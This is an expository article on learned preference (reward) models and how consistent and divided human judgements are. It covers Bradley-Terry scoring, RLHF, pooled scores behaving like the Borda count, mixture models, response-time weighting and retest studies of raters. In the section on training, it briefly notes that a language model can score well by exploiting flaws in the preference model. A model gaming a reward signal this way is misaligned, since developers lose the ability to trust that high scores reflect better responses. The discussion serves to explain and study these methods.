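# Learned preference models as stand-ins for human judgement, and how consistent and clustered human evaluations are

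## What a preference model is and how ratings become one

A preference model, or reward model, is a statistical model that developers train on human judgements to predict new ones. Its input is usually a prompt and a language model's response, and its output is a single number, which should be higher for responses people would like more. Developers use this number where they would otherwise need a human judgement. Raters, the people who supply the judgements, may be paid annotators, users who vote or, in the older literature on food, tasters on a panel. Preference models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that makes a language model more likely to produce responses that the preference model scores highly.

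Developers replace human raters mainly because human ratings are expensive and slow to collect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts the price of one human preference label at about one dollar to more than ten, against less than a cent for a label from a language model. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor as costing around $500,000 and running for six weeks, and says the buyer can expect to throw out a good part of the early batches. Ratings also become less useful as the model in training changes, because they help most when they concern responses from that model or a closely related one.

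In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a 2024 benchmark for reward models, Frick, Li and colleagues generated sixteen responses to each of 8,000 prompts, 128,000 in all, and had each of nine reward models pick the best response to every prompt. Finding the best of sixteen by comparing two at a time takes fifteen judgements, so human raters would have needed to make 120,000 judgements to replace one reward model. At Lambert's prices, those judgements would have cost between $120,000 and $1.2 million or more, for a fairly small training run.

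### From one choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) that shares its title with Lambert's book, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. One person asked who the president of South Africa was. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The training data includes the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. This rater may have known the right name, liked the caution, or assumed the longer answer was better.

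The preference model itself usually starts out as an ordinary language model. Engineers remove its last layer, which would predict the next word, and attach one that produces a single number. The network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA), and the new layer weights these and adds them up. Suppose that partway through training GPT-4's answer has a score of 1.2 and the other answer 0.4. The Bradley-Terry model converts the two scores into the probability that a rater chooses the first:

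P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores and e is a constant, about 2.718. The gap between the scores is 0.8, e^−0.8 is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will choose GPT-4's answer 69% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%. As Liu and colleagues point out, this is why comparisons can identify only differences between scores. A score of 1.2 on its own is no evidence that the response is good.

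Training then needs a measure of how wrong the prediction was. For a single judgement the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

loss = −ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

The rater chose GPT-4's answer, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater had chosen the other answer, which the model gave a 31% probability, the loss would have been 1.17. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all the judgements, and a surprising choice moves the scores further than an expected one. In this example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of 0.69 for the surprising choice and 0.31 for the expected one.

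If a hundred people judge the same pair and 69 choose GPT-4's answer, the average loss is lowest, about 0.62, when the gap is 0.8. A gap of 3, which amounts to 95% confidence in the majority's choice, raises the loss to 0.98 because the 31 dissenting choices add much more to it. A well-fitted gap therefore reflects how divided the choices were as well as which response won. In practice, many pairs receive only one judgement, and the network has to infer the division from similar pairs. The formula has no term for the rater, so everyone's choices go into one score per response. This makes it a pooled model, which Liu and colleagues say assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences.

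### What the score is for

In training, the language model writes responses, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting version, because otherwise the language model can learn to score well by exploiting flaws in the preference model rather than by writing better responses. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate preference model and applies the same loss to the language model's own probabilities. This is much simpler but still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

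A score can also be useful without further training. In a procedure called best-of-N, a developer generates several responses to a prompt, scores each, and shows the user only the highest-scoring one.

Preference models can also be used to rank whole systems. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, users see responses from two language models and vote for one. The operators fit the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, with one score per system instead of one per response. A preference model can replace the voters, but one that ranks systems well is not necessarily good for training. Frick and colleagues trained a copy of the same language model with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. The better a reward model matched people's choices on individual pairs, the better people tended to like the language model trained with it. How well the reward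 model ordered whole systems was almost unrelated to how much people liked the trained model. Errors on single pairs can average out over a ranking, but a language model can learn to exploit them during training. Nine reward models are a small sample, though, and the experiment used only one training method.

### Ratings, comparisons and votes

The example above used a paired comparison, in which a rater sees two responses and says which is better. Developers also collect other kinds of judgement, and each loses different information.

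A rating scores how good a single response is on a scale, say from 1 to 5. Raters have no common standard for these scores, so one rater's 4 may be another's 3, and the same rater may grow stricter over an afternoon. This makes ratings less informative than they seem, although they look like the richest kind of feedback. To train on ratings with the loss above, developers first have to turn them into pairs. Lambert describes one method, which pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one and discards the distance between the two ratings.

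Paired comparisons avoid the problem of raters applying different standards when they score answers, and most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade either. But comparisons don't record how good either answer is, so the preferred one may still be wrong. Some interfaces let raters indicate how strongly they prefer one answer, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one. Early work on Anthropic's Claude used the eight-point scale but reduced the ratings to a simple choice before training the reward model, so slight and strong preferences counted the same.

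User votes come from people using a system for their own purposes. They may press a thumbs-up button, pick one of several images from a generator, or vote on Arena, which also allows a tie. These votes cost little to collect and concern prompts that people really had. However, the voters are self-selected and have no instructions or training, and we cannot tell from a thumbs-up on one response what the user would have thought of another. Each person also tends to cast few votes. Frick and colleagues' benchmark has 16,038 human votes from 6,120 people, an average of fewer than three each. This helps keep any one voter from dominating, but makes it almost impossible to check whether a given voter would choose the same way twice.

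All three kinds share certain biases. Lambert lists a preference for longer answers, for particular formatting and for answers that flatter the user's stated beliefs. A preference model can learn any of these biases.

### Where the formula came from

Paired comparison goes back to psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the sensation an item produces varies from one occasion to the next around a fixed average, following the bell-shaped normal curve. In his model, a person who compares two items reports which sensation was stronger on that occasion. Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo arrived at what is now called the Bradley-Terry formula while working out how to rate chess players. It is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it again in 1952.

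Bradley (1982) wrote in *Paired Comparisons* that his interest in the subject arose from sensory difference testing, which uses laboratory tests to find out whether people can tell samples of food or drink apart. Pairs suited tasters because palates tire and people judge taste or smell more easily with few samples at a time. In Bradley's notation, each item has a "worth", and the chance of choosing an item is its worth divided by the sum of the two worths. If worth is e raised to the power of the score, the example above becomes 3.32/(3.32 + 1.49), again 69%. Thurstone's normal curve gives very similar answers, and Bradley cites a comparison of the two models on data about typewriter carbon paper.

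One of Bradley's examples shows how the formula can predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. Tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product and preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 trials, but nobody compared versions 3 and 4. The fitted worths were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14, which imply that tasters would choose version 3 over version 4 about 62% of the time. The formula can make this prediction because it describes all six pairs with three free numbers. It requires only that the comparisons be connected, meaning that no group of items is left uncompared with the rest. The entry *Bradley-Terry model* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the same condition. A preference model makes the same kind of prediction on a far larger scale, for responses that no rater has seen.

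Bradley reported that the model usually fitted data from food and consumer testing well. When it fitted poorly, one of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked. He also gave a test for disagreement between groups of judges, and illustrated it with two tasters of roast pork whose preferences conflicted.

The formula took on its present role in artificial intelligence in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices between short video clips to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. OpenAI applied the method to text in 2019 and to summaries in 2020. For InstructGPT, published in 2022, it fine-tuned a language model on human-written answers, trained a reward model on comparisons, and then optimized the language model against the reward model. This procedure became standard, and ChatGPT followed at the end of that year.

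### Preference models in 2026

For mathematics and code, developers now rely largely on checkable rewards instead of preference models, where a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), an overview of fast decision-making models, credits DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with showing how well such rules can work. The guide notes that these rules are quick and reproducible but cover only tasks with an unambiguous right answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the opposite trade-off for preference models, which apply to almost anything but need preference data and can be opaque.

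Language-model judges fall between the two. They are general language models that a developer instructs to grade or compare responses, often using a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that the judge checks one at a time. This extends automatic grading to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that the reward then depends strongly on the judge's quality.

Developers combine these methods. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes a hybrid of rules, reward models that score a finished response, and generative reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a score. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, describes using checkable rewards where possible and, elsewhere, a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference. The developers train this reward model on preference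 pairs with essentially the loss given above, so judges and preference models are not sharply distinct. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the leading models still comes from people. Checkable rewards don't cover tone, style, helpfulness and tact, where raters probably have the most room to differ.

### Three sources of disagreement

Take the hundred raters again, 69 of whom chose GPT-4's answer. At least three quite different populations could have produced that result.

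One possibility is that each rater would choose GPT-4's answer about 69 times in 100, depending on attention, mood or which details they noticed. This is inconsistency within a person, the kind of variation Thurstone had in mind. If the same people judged the pair again, many would change their choice, but the share choosing GPT-4's answer would stay close to 69%. Raters can also differ in how inconsistent they are. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score gap by a reliability figure for each rater. With a gap of 0.8, a rater with a reliability of 2 would choose the higher-scoring answer 83% of the time, and a rater with a reliability of 0.5 would choose it 60% of the time.

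Alternatively, 69 people always prefer the fuller answer and 31 always prefer a bare name. Their disagreement reflects stable personal taste, so more judgements from the same people would not remove it.

Preferences may instead vary by group, such as country, age band or profession. If fifty raters from one country chose GPT-4's answer 90% of the time and fifty from another chose it 48% of the time, the total would again be 69, which describes neither country. This difference in averages does not by itself make the two groups separate clusters, since many of their members may still have similar preferences.

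The Bradley-Terry gap is 0.8 in all three cases, and real data will usually contain some mixture of them, but each case calls for a quite different response from the developer. If raters are inconsistent, the developer should collect more judgements, which average the inconsistency out. If raters have stable but different tastes, a system that gives everyone the majority's answer will always give 31 people in 100 the one they like less. If groups differ, the score depends on whom the developer recruited. With eighty raters from the first country and twenty from the second, the same answer would have been preferred about 82% of the time.

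## What choices can and cannot reveal in theory

In 1952 Bradley and Terry illustrated their formula with roast pork from pigs raised on three different diets. Two judges each compared every pair of diets five times, so a diet could win at most ten of a judge's fifteen comparisons. The three diets won 1, 7 and 7 times with Judge 1 and 7, 5 and 3 times with Judge 2, for pooled totals of 8, 12 and 10.

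Those pooled totals look like the choices of people who can hardly tell the diets apart. The test Bradley describes for any difference between the diets gives a chi-square of 1.08, with 2 degrees of freedom. Chi-square measures how far results lie from what a hypothesis predicts, and judges choosing at random would produce a value at least this large 58% of the time. A separate test for disagreement between the judges gives 8.50, and a value at least that large would occur about 1.4% of the time if both had the same preferences. Judge 1 disliked the diet that Judge 2 chose most often, and pooling their choices nearly cancelled the two opinions. The formula fitted to the pooled data gives diet 1 a 37% chance of beating diet 2. Fitted to each judge separately, it gives 10% for Judge 1 and 64% for Judge 2.

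Fifteen choices per judge provide little evidence. Judge 2's choices alone are compatible with guessing (chi-square 2.2), so the safest interpretation is that Judge 1 had a clear dislike that Judge 2 did not share. Even this conclusion requires knowing who made each choice and having several choices from each judge.

### Asking the same person twice

Suppose 100 people each choose once between responses A and B, and 50 choose A. They may all be indifferent, or half may prefer A and half may prefer B. Telling these cases apart requires more than one choice per person. If everyone chooses at random both times, about 25 people will choose A twice, 25 will choose B twice, and 50 will switch. If people do have preferences and each chooses their favorite 90% of the time, someone who prefers A chooses it twice with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and someone who prefers B chooses A twice with probability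 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The average is 0.41, so about 41 people will choose A twice, 41 will choose B twice, and 18 will switch.

Market researchers call this method repeated pair testing. *Consumer Testing A Guide to Product Development*, an article in the Journal of the Society of Cosmetic Chemists, describes giving respondents the same two samples again under different code numbers so that they do not recognize them. According to the article, a researcher cannot tell from an ordinary preference test whether people notice a difference or are naming a favorite out of politeness.

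The number of switchers alone is not enough to tell how many people were guessing. The trade magazine Quirk's gives an example in which 40 respondents switch from A to B and 40 from B to A. The conventional reading is that these 80 people could not tell the products apart. Since guessers give the same answer twice half the time, about 80 more guessers should be among the people who seemed consistent. By that reasoning, 18 switchers in 100 imply 36 guessers and 64 people with fixed tastes. Such a population would produce 41, 18 and 41, but the two camps produced the same result with nobody guessing.

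| Population of 100 | Choose A on one trial | A twice | One of each | B twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All indifferent | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Two camps, each 90% consistent with its taste | 50 | 41 | 18 | 41 |
| 32 always A, 32 always B, 36 guessers | 50 | 41 | 18 | 41 |

A third round would not distinguish the camps from the population with guessers either. In both, about 36 or 37 people in 100 would choose A every time, the same number would choose B every time, and 27 would vary. A fourth round would reveal a difference, because about 5 people in 100 would split their choices evenly in the camps, compared with 13 or 14 in the population with guessers. Christensen, in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, calls it almost always unreasonable to assume that some people always notice a difference while others always guess. Most people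 probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

The beta-binomial model allows for this. A plain binomial model gives everyone the same probability of choosing A, while the beta-binomial lets the probability vary from person to person along a flexible curve, which can be bell-shaped, flat or U-shaped. Young-Xu and Chan (2008), in *Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate*, explain the model for medical research, where the "people" are clinical studies with different rates of side effects. It has two parameters: μ, the average probability, and γ, which is 0 if everyone has the same probability and 1 if each person always makes the same choice. When k people make n choices each, an estimate of γ is

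γ = nS / [k(n − 1)μ(1 − μ)] − 1/(n − 1)

Here S is the sum, over all people, of the squared difference between a person's share of A choices and the overall share. With the two camps, 82 people differ from the overall share by 0.5 and 18 match it, so S is 82 × 0.25 = 20.5 and γ is 0.64. With 100 indifferent people, S is 12.5 and γ is 0. With one choice per person, n − 1 is zero, so the formula is undefined.

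Standard tests of whether γ is above zero are unreliable because γ cannot be negative, so zero lies at the edge of its range. Young-Xu and Chan recommend Tarone's Z, which behaves like a standard normal variable when people do not differ. Z is 6.4 for the two camps, far higher than chance would plausibly produce, and 0 for the indifferent population.

Skipping the test can lead to false positives. Young-Xu and Chan cite a simulation by Ennis and Bi in which the usual binomial test, applied to data with this extra variation, gave false positives 44% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Two hundred choices from 100 people with firm tastes contain less information about the population than 200 choices from 200 people.

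A high γ is not evidence of clusters, because a smooth U-shaped curve, with people at every point between the extremes, can also have a γ of 0.64 and produce the same split of 41, 18 and 41.

### The accuracy ceiling

If people do not always repeat their own choices, no predictor can be right every time. How often they repeat them sets limits on how accurate even the best predictor can be.

Take one person and one pair of responses, and let m be the probability of the choice that person is likelier to make. The best prediction is always that choice, and it is right with probability m. Two independent judgements agree if the person makes the likelier choice both times or the less likely one both times, so the rate of agreement s is

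s = m² + (1 − m)²

Solving for m gives

m = (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

If s is 0.68, √(2s − 1) is 0.6 and m is 0.8. A person who agrees with their own earlier choice 68% of the time could therefore be 80% predictable.

That calculation treats every pair as equally hard. Suppose the person has a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and chooses at random, with equal odds, on the other 64%. Repeated judgements agree on all of the first group and half of the second, so overall agreement is again 68%. But the best predictor is right only 68% of the time, because nothing can predict the random choices. For any single pair m is at least as large as s, so the average accuracy cannot fall below the average agreement. The square-root curve flattens as it rises, so a mixture of easy and hard pairs can only lower the average accuracy from the value the formula gives. These two cases are therefore the extremes,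 and the best predictor's accuracy lies between s and (1 + √(2s − 1))/2. At 60% agreement the range is 60% to 72%, and at 90% it is 90% to 95%.

A preference model can match 75% of a rater's choices even if the rater repeats only 68% of them, without any error or leak in the data. The model always predicts the rater's likelier choice, while the rater sometimes makes the less likely one.

The same algebra applies to two raters drawn at random if m is the share of the population that chooses the more popular response. It then bounds the accuracy of a pooled model, which is given the responses but not the identity of the rater. In the two-camp example, two random raters agree 50% of the time, so a pooled model cannot do better than chance. Each person's own repeated choices agree 82% of the time, and a predictor given each person's camp would be right 90% of the time. A developer who measured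 only agreement between raters might wrongly conclude that the choices were pure noise.

All this assumes that the two judgements are independent and that the person's probabilities stay the same between them. The ceiling will look too high if a rater remembers the first answer and repeats it for consistency, and too low if the rater has changed their mind in the meantime. Psychologists have argued over whether one person's repeated choices are independent. Michael Birnbaum proposed statistical tests of this, but Cha, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reply*, objected that the tests have unknown rates of false positives and that their results do not replicate within the same participant.

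The bound also assumes a forced choice without ties, and raters who resemble the people whose choices the model will predict. It applies to single judgements. If 80% of people prefer option A in every pair, a predictor can be right nearly every time about the majority of a large panel, but only 80% of the time about one member. The repeat tests in the next section measure how often people make the same choice again.

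### What a pooled score represents

To see what a pooled model's score represents when raters have different tastes, suppose that a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer. Sixty of 100 raters rank them short, medium, long, from best to worst. The other 40 rank them medium, long, short. Every rater always chooses according to their ranking, and the raters judge all three pairs equally often.

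| Answer | Chosen over short | Chosen over medium | Chosen over long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters choose the short answer over each of the other two, but the medium answer has the highest average and the highest Bradley-Terry score. The fitted scores imply that 58% of raters would choose the medium answer over the short one, but 60% actually choose the short one.

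This average is essentially the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the result is general. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is, which criterion they have in mind, or a momentary lapse. When choices depend on hidden context, a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks the options by their Borda counts, given unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning and collective decisions, points out that such a model therefore has the rule's known faults. For example, it can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head, as it did with the short answer.

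The pooled winner need not be the option that people like most on average either. Suppose we could measure how much each rater likes each answer on a scale from 0 to 10. If the sixty give the short answer 10, the medium 5 and the long 4, while the forty give the medium answer 6, the long 5 and the short 4, the short answer averages 7.6 and the medium 5.4. If instead the sixty care little (6 for short, 5 for medium, 4 for long) and the forty care a great deal (10 for medium, 9 for long, 0 for short), the short answer averages 3.6 and the medium 7.0. Every choice in the table is the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, however many comparisons it has.

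One example is a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. For a minority of users, the information may decide whether they can afford college. A model trained on all users' comparisons together learns to leave out the grant, because each comparison counts the same however much the rater cares about it.

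The two rankings agree if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every option, so that no option is more divisive than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options numbered from 0 to 1, each with an average utility equal to its number, but above 0.8 half the people received twice the average and half received nothing. The learned scores followed the Borda count, which falls by half at 0.8 even though the average keeps rising.

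Arguably, a developer should want a compromise. All 100 raters rank the medium answer first or second, while 40 rank the short answer last, so a developer who has to give everybody the same response could reasonably choose the medium one. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that maximizing average utility gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences. Maximizing the average also requires that one person's 10 mean the same as another's.

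This is a good argument for compromise, but a weaker one for the pooled score. If the long answer were removed, the short answer would win 60 to 40, even though nobody had changed their mind. So the compromise depends on which other responses are in the data, and developers rarely choose those with fairness between raters in mind. Elections have a fixed list of candidates, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's argument that language models are different, because their possible responses are practically endless and the model writing them changes as the data comes in. With two opposed camps and only two responses, there may be no compromise. The pooled scores come out equal, just as they would if nobody had a preference.

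Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the sixty falsely claimed to prefer the long answer to the medium one, the medium answer's average would drop to 40%, the long answer's would rise to 50%, and the short answer would win with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the model produce a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness data, and 53% when it was trained on both without labels to distinguish them. On prompts that trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary model trained on both kinds of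 data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained on harmlessness alone. Ranking responses by the low end of their distributions reduced the 25% figure to 13% in the best case.

A wide distribution is therefore a useful warning that something is missing. But hidden context, as they define it, includes a rater's own random errors, so the width alone does not show whether people disagree with one another or are individually inconsistent.

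### Choices that go in circles

Because the Bradley-Terry formula gives each response a single score, it cannot represent a cycle. If 70% of raters choose A over B and 70% choose B over C, the formula must predict that 84% choose A over C.

Real populations can violate this even when each person's preferences are consistent. In a classic example from the Marquis de Condorcet, a third of the people rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The formula gives all three options equal scores, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

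Bradley's test of fit would detect the problem. With 100 comparisons per pair, split 67 to 33, it gives a chi-square of about 35 with 1 degree of freedom. On the taste test with four versions of a product, it gives only 2.0 with 2 degrees of freedom, so Bradley saw no reason to doubt the model there. But the test needs many judgements of the same pairs, and most preference datasets have few.

A single person may also choose in circles, for instance by attending to accuracy in one pair, tone in the next and length in the third. This is hard to prove from how often the person makes each choice. For example, someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A 66% of the time, and have all three preferences reversed the other 34%. Their preferences always form a cycle, but someone who switched between ordinary rankings, none of which contains a cycle, could make each choice exactly as often. To distinguish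 the two, a researcher would have to look at which choices the person makes together in the same sitting.

### Fitting several sets of scores

If one set of scores cannot represent several tastes, developers can fit more than one. In a mixture model, each rater is assumed to belong to one of a few types, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores, and developers estimate the scores and the size of each type together. The usual procedure, expectation-maximization, starts from a guess about the types. It calculates the probability that each rater belongs to each type, refits every type's scores with the raters weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In the two-camp example, a rater who has chosen A once has a 90% probability of belonging to camp A. If the rater then chooses A again, the probability rises to almost 99%, and if the rater chooses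 B instead, it returns to 50%.

Different mixtures can produce the same comparisons. Every pair of responses splits evenly if half of a population ranks them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, but also if the population is divided equally among all six possible rankings. Anonymous comparisons can't distinguish these populations, even though B is everyone's middle choice in the first and the favorite of a third of the people in the second. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) notes that mixtures can predict choices better when, say, adults and children like different films. It adds that even the basic question of when data can determine a mixture is not fully understood for Bradley-Terry models.

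Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, proved more broadly that even with infinitely many users, a finite number of two-way comparisons from each is not enough to identify the users' underlying preferences. Rankings of three or more responses can identify them, even if the rankings are incomplete. In the example above, a single ranking from each person would show whether B ever came first. This suggests a fairly easy change to how developers collect data, although ranking three long responses takes a rater more effort than choosing between two. Chidambaram and colleagues also adapted direct preference optimization to train a separate language model for each type of user, and combined these into one model that limits how badly any type does compared with its own best option.

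A mixture model can fit well even if its types are not clusters. A procedure set to find two types will return two, whether the population contains two separate groups or varies continuously. Later tests of such models address whether fitted groups and individual profiles predict better in practice.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a model that infers a new person's preferences from examples of that person's choices, without retraining. It proves that the model can remain wrong about some people even with unlimited examples, and describes the task as fundamentally impossible from two-way choices alone. The claim of impossibility seems too strong, because the proof concerns a transformer with one simplified layer, which has to turn choices into preferences by a fixed linear rule. If a person follows the Bradley-Terry formula and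 the relevant features of the responses are known, ordinary logistic regression on enough of that person's choices would recover the preferences, though the practical problem is getting enough choices from one person.

### Response time as a measure of strength

Comparisons record which response someone prefers but not how strongly. More consistent raters do not solve this, because a person who always chooses A may prefer it slightly or enormously. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose measuring strength by timing the raters, assuming that people decide faster when their preference is stronger.

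They rely on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions. In this model, a person's impression of the two responses wanders at random but drifts steadily toward the one the person likes better. The speed of the drift, v, is the difference in utility between the two responses. The person decides when the impression reaches a boundary at distance b on either side of its starting point. The probability of choosing the better-liked response is then 1/(1 + e^(−2bv)), so the choices alone, without the decision times, follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

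Decision times add the most information where choices are no longer informative. With b set to 1, a person with a drift of 2 chooses their favorite 98.2% of the time and takes 0.48 time units on average to decide. Doubling the drift to 4 raises the share only to 99.97%, but cuts the average decision time by about half, to 0.25.

Now suppose that 60 people prefer A with a drift of 1, and 40 prefer B with a drift of 3. About 53% of choices go to A, but the average preference favors B by 0.6. Response times give evidence of this, because most of the people choosing B decide more than twice as fast as those choosing A. Echenique and colleagues derive a formula that weights each choice by its response time, with very fast choices counting heavily. They prove that the weighted average approaches the population's true average preference as the data grows, even if each anonymous rater makes only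 one choice. They also estimate the boundary b from the response times.

Their test on real people used an existing dataset in which 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They fitted preferences to each participant separately, averaged them, and then tried to recover the direction of that average from anonymous samples. The method that used response times reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Using response times therefore cut the angular error from about 6.5 degrees to about 3.6. The improvement is real, but the ordinary method was already close, and choices about money with two simple features are very different from judgements of essays or medical advice.

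The proposal depends heavily on everyone having the same boundary. A hasty person with mild preferences can decide as fast as a careful person with strong ones. If young raters click faster than old ones, the method will assign the young stronger preferences. Echenique and colleagues name differences in caution as a limitation and discuss possible adjustments. They also discuss an adjustment for the time people need to take in the options before deciding. This time could be a serious problem with chatbots, since a rater may spend a minute reading two answers and a second choosing between them. The estimate of b is especially sensitive to reading time because it depends mostly on the shortest response times.

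Response times cannot establish whether one person's strength of preference can be compared with another's. Echenique and colleagues assume it can, treating a faster drift as more utility on the same scale for everyone. Without some such assumption, an average preference has no clear meaning. Response times could still, for example, help a developer find pairs on which a minority chooses unusually fast and ask those raters why. Standard preference datasets do not yet record response times, although doing so would take almost no extra effort.

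## Repeat tests of the same person

A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, is the most direct evidence on whether people repeat their own judgements of AI outputs. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories and facts about their lives. A language model answered each question twice, once with some of those facts and once without. Participants then compared the two answers on a five-point scale from A being much better to B being much better, with "about the same" in the middle.

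Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). This happened in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called the answer much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it only slightly better.

The other 24 comparisons may not all have been reversals, because a participant who first found A slightly better and later found the two about the same also counts as inconsistent. In the main study, 18% of judgements were ties. Someone answering at random with that rate of ties would repeat an earlier preference only 41% of the time, so even the slight preferences may contain some signal.

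Ten people are too few to establish a rate. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 57% to 77%, and a gap as large as the one between strong and slight preferences would arise by chance about one time in six. But the comparisons are not independent, because each person contributed seven or eight of them, and one careless participant could move the total by several points. People who return for a second session may be more careful than those who don't. The researchers also chose, for each person, the 15 pairs out of 100 whose answers differed most because of the remembered facts. Ordinary pairs differ less, so people would probably repeat their choices on them less often.

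The researchers nevertheless used the result to decide which judgements to keep. They trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with a strong preference, where it correctly predicted 72.8% of choices. By the ceiling formula, a repeat rate of 73.9% implies a best possible accuracy between 74% and 85%, so the model may be anywhere from about 1 to 12 percentage points below the best possible.

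### Larger retests

Ordinary preference datasets cannot supply a larger retest, because the same rater rarely sees the same response twice. The largest study close to a retest is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 participants from the PRISM dataset two years later. Each participant talked with four language models at once, ranked the four conversations, and rated each one from 0 to 100. Across 1,855 sets of conversations, the top-rated conversation was also ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The ratings and rankings put about 79% of all possible pairs in the same order.

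These numbers come from far more people than the three-day retest, but they measure something slightly different. Participants gave both judgements in one sitting, so they could remember the first while making the second, which should raise agreement, but they also used two different methods, which should lower it. The result shows that people contradict themselves fairly often even within minutes, but it does not show which method is more consistent.

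The same participants seemed much more consistent about what they want from AI in general. In 2023, each had written a short statement of how a language model should behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed them these statements in 2025, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences, although 47% chose to edit them. However, agreeing with one's own general statement is much easier than choosing the same reply from a pair again without seeing one's earlier choice.

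A few smaller studies of AI-written text do include true repeats. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate pairs of chatbot responses on a five-point scale for overall similarity, similarity of form and similarity of meaning, and later showed them some pairs again in reverse order. Of the 24 repeated ratings on each question, 16 matched the original score for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No rating changed by more than one point.

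Different people agreed much less about meaning than about form. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form. So each person seems to have had a fairly steady idea of when two texts have the same meaning, but those ideas differed between people, which a repeat test alone would not have shown.

*PriorProof* (2026) used comparisons instead of ratings. Its raters judged twelve pairs of formal mathematical proofs three times each. Three raters matched their own majority choice in 35, 35 and 33 of the 36 showings, where random answers would give 27 on average. Any two of a rater's answers to the same pair agreed 94%, 94% and 83% of the time, respectively. But the researchers had dropped a fourth rater, who spent about seven seconds on material that they expected to take 90 to 120. Their official reason was a consistency test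 that they devised only after computing the results with all four raters. The remaining three are therefore a selected group, and judging proofs against a stated criterion is different from choosing a preferred chatbot reply.

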